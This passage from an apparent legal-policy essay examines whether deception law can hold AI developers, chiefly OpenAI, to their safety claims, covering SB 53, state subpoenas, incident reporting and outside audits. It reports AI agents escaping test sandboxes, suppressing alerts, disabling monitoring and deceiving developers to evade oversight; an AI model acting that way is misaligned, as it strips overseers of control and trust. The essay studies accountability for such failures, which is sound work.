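Developers sometimes report measured results, such as OpenAI's "high" rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. A business customer would probably take the rating to mean that OpenAI had tested the model's hacking ability and found it above a set threshold. That claim could affect the decision to buy, and OpenAI's test records would show whether it was true. There is little reason to suspect exaggeration because the rating is unflattering, but a low rating would deserve more suspicion. A developer that gave its model too little time or poor tools during testing, then advertised that the model could not hack, would repeat Workado's mistake of relying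 on an unsuitable test.

Even an accurate rating can mislead by implication. Some readers of OpenAI's framework may have assumed that a "high" rating meant all the special safeguards were in place, which the Midas Project disputes.

Deception law is best suited to claims about current practice, such as the assurances in Bonta's complaint about secure test environments and constant oversight. A court can check these against logs, staffing schedules and internal messages, much as the SEC did with Presto's statements about automation.

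In 2024, a federal judge in New York allowed the SEC to pursue a fraud claim against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had penetrated, over a security statement on its website. The statement described password rules and access controls that SolarWinds allegedly did not follow. The judge dismissed claims based on vaguer praise of the company's security in blog posts and press releases. The SEC dropped the case in 2025 without proving its allegations, but a judge could distinguish OpenAI's specific statements from its vague ones in the same way.

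Promises about future conduct are harder for advertising law to police. Several developers have said they would pause development if their models approached certain dangers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises. A promise is clearly deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, but that is difficult to prove. If the company meant it in 2024 and changed its mind in 2026, the original statement may have been honest.

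A company that drops a promise can still mislead people if it leaves them believing that the promise applies. SB 53 reduces this risk by requiring a large developer to follow its own framework while it is in force, and to publish any material change, and the reason for it, within 30 days. Customers should therefore find out that a promise has been withdrawn, but the law does not stop the developer from withdrawing it just when it would start to matter.

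General assurances of safety are the hardest to judge. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, alleges that OpenAI claims ChatGPT "is safe" while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to hurt themselves or others. No reasonable adult expects a product with more than a billion users never to cause harm, so OpenAI could argue that the claim is puffery. But a parent who reads it on a page about teenagers' accounts may take it to mean that the chatbot will not discuss suicide methods with a child, which a tester can check.

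Uber advertised "the safest ride on the road" and praised its background checks on drivers, which did not use fingerprints. Prosecutors in San Francisco and Los Angeles sued under the same California unfair competition law that Bonta is using. In 2016 Uber agreed to pay at least $10 million and to stop using the phrase. The general slogan was easier to attack because Uber had cited its background checks as the basis for it.

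### The case for using deception law

Experts disagree about how safe an advanced AI model must be before a company may train, test or release it. A judge applying deception law does not have to settle this. If OpenAI told the public that it constantly monitored its tests, the judge can decide whether it did without deciding how much oversight is enough. The developer has in effect set its own standard, and would struggle to argue that the standard is unreasonable or technically impossible.

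The nuisance claim lacks this advantage. To decide whether OpenAI's testing was an unreasonable danger to the public, the judge will need some idea of what reasonable testing looks like, so OpenAI's comparison with other labs could become important.

Deception law also exists already. Legislators do not have to predict which risks will matter, and prosecutors can apply the same rule to a chatbot for teenagers and a swarm of hacking agents. The law may also help careful developers. Good monitoring costs money, and a lab that pays for it gains little if a competitor can falsely claim to do the same. If false claims carry legal risk, customers have more reason to believe true ones.

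A company can lower the standard that deception law holds it to by promising less. A developer that truthfully announces "we do not monitor our tests" has not deceived anyone, even if its tests are extremely dangerous. Deception law can make safety claims more reliable, but other laws are needed to ensure that AI systems and their testing are safe.

### Rare disasters and private evidence

Suppose a developer advertises that its model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, when the real chance is 1 in 100. The claim understates the risk by a factor of at least 100, yet there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and the developer could point to its clean record the whole time. The developer also can't prove its claim by running more tests, because no one can stage catastrophes to count them.

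Under the substantiation rule, a court could still ask what grounds the developer had for its number. It could also look at smaller, more frequent failures, such as agents leaving a test environment or switching off a monitor. These can be counted, and they are warning signs of something worse. A developer that wants to make a claim it can support should probably talk about these failures.

The records of such failures are usually inside the company, and there are no public test results to use instead, as there were in the IntelliVision case. Several states have been trying to get OpenAI's records:

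- In August 2026 a group of attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records about the attack, according to City & State PA (2026).
- On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena about the company's oversight and safeguards.
- At the end of September California served a subpoena of its own, as the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records.

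Bonta complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri told Boone that the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. Now that there is a lawsuit, a judge can settle the dispute by ordering OpenAI to hand over documents, though OpenAI could object on trade secret and security grounds.

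Employees are another source of evidence. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff for telling the attorney general about a violation, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that the monitoring does not work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

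### Late suits and harm to strangers

California sued about four months after the attack, which is fast by legal standards but was still too late for Hugging Face. Before July, an outsider had little reason to doubt what OpenAI allegedly said about its test environments, and no prosecutor had checked. A late correction is tolerable for a claim about an accounting program, because the company can refund its customers, but refunds would do little to remedy a disaster that kills people.

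The threat of a suit may make other developers check their statements sooner, but there is little evidence that such cases deter anyone. An injunction is probably the more useful remedy. If the court orders OpenAI to meet specific conditions before it tests models that can hack, the order could prevent a later accident, though it would bind only OpenAI.

The people most at risk may also have bought nothing, while deception law applies to claims that matter to consumers. A ChatGPT subscriber might not care how OpenAI tests unreleased models. If an escaped agent deleted a hospital's records, the hospital would care a great deal, but it may never have read OpenAI's marketing. Like the job applicants whom Aon's tests rejected, the hospital would benefit from a deception case only if the company changed what it does.

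OpenAI's safety claims may be material to at least some of its business customers. A bank that gives OpenAI's agents access to its systems has good reason to ask whether the company can keep those agents under control. For everyone else, Bonta has to rely on the nuisance claim or on the wider idea of unfair conduct.

### Is it safer to say nothing?

Two developers might have test environments that are equally easy for an AI system to escape. One publishes thirty pages about its monitoring, and several sentences turn out to be wrong. The other writes only that it "takes safety seriously." After an accident, a prosecutor could fill a complaint with quotations from the first company but would find almost nothing to use against the second. This gives lawyers at both companies a reason to keep safety statements vague.

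Bonta's case gives this worry some support. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure, in early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers and regulators need to see findings like these. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others could have had failures without disclosing them.

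An admission is not deceptive, however. OpenAI is in trouble over its earlier reassurances, which the later reports make look worse. A developer that publishes a monitoring method with its known failures gives a prosecutor much less evidence of deception than one that publishes only the method. SB 53's good-faith exception also protects a researcher's honest and reasonable conclusion that later proves wrong.

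That answer is weaker in practice, because a company's lawyers cannot always tell which sentence will look misleading in two years, and deleting a paragraph is easier than verifying it. The danger that companies will cut too much seems small for advertising, where saying a little less would do no harm, and larger for voluntary research reports.

### Disclosure and outside audits

The law can address silence by requiring disclosure, as SB 53 partly does. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Prosecutors then have written statements to check, even from a company that would rather not make any.

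The duty is weaker for models that a developer uses only internally. The developer sends summaries of its risk assessments for these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The developer may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it describes what it removed and why. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how agents escaped could help someone repeat the escape. But OpenAI's alleged failures happened during internal testing, which is the stage the public learns least about.

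SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. KQED concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the July attack. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline but uses the same definition, so it probably would not have required a report either.

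A federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by requiring companies to report loss of control even when it causes no injury, according to a July summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). If a law like that had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report many of its 80 or more incidents when they happened, depending on how regulators defined "loss of control". Its competitors would have had to report theirs too, so the more candid companies would no longer stand out.

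Because mandatory reports still come from the developer, the same proposal would have the government license independent organizations to verify what developers do. An auditor with access to the logs could check before an accident whether a company really monitors every test. The auditor could not certify that a catastrophe will never happen, so a developer that advertised the audit as proof of safety would be making a new claim that the audit did not support.

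The allegations about Evolv's "fully independent" test report show what else can go wrong. A government license would help exclude incompetent auditors, but a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor could still favor one that asks easy questions. It would be safer if the regulator assigned the auditor, the developer paid a fixed fee, and the auditor could publish its main findings without the developer's approval.
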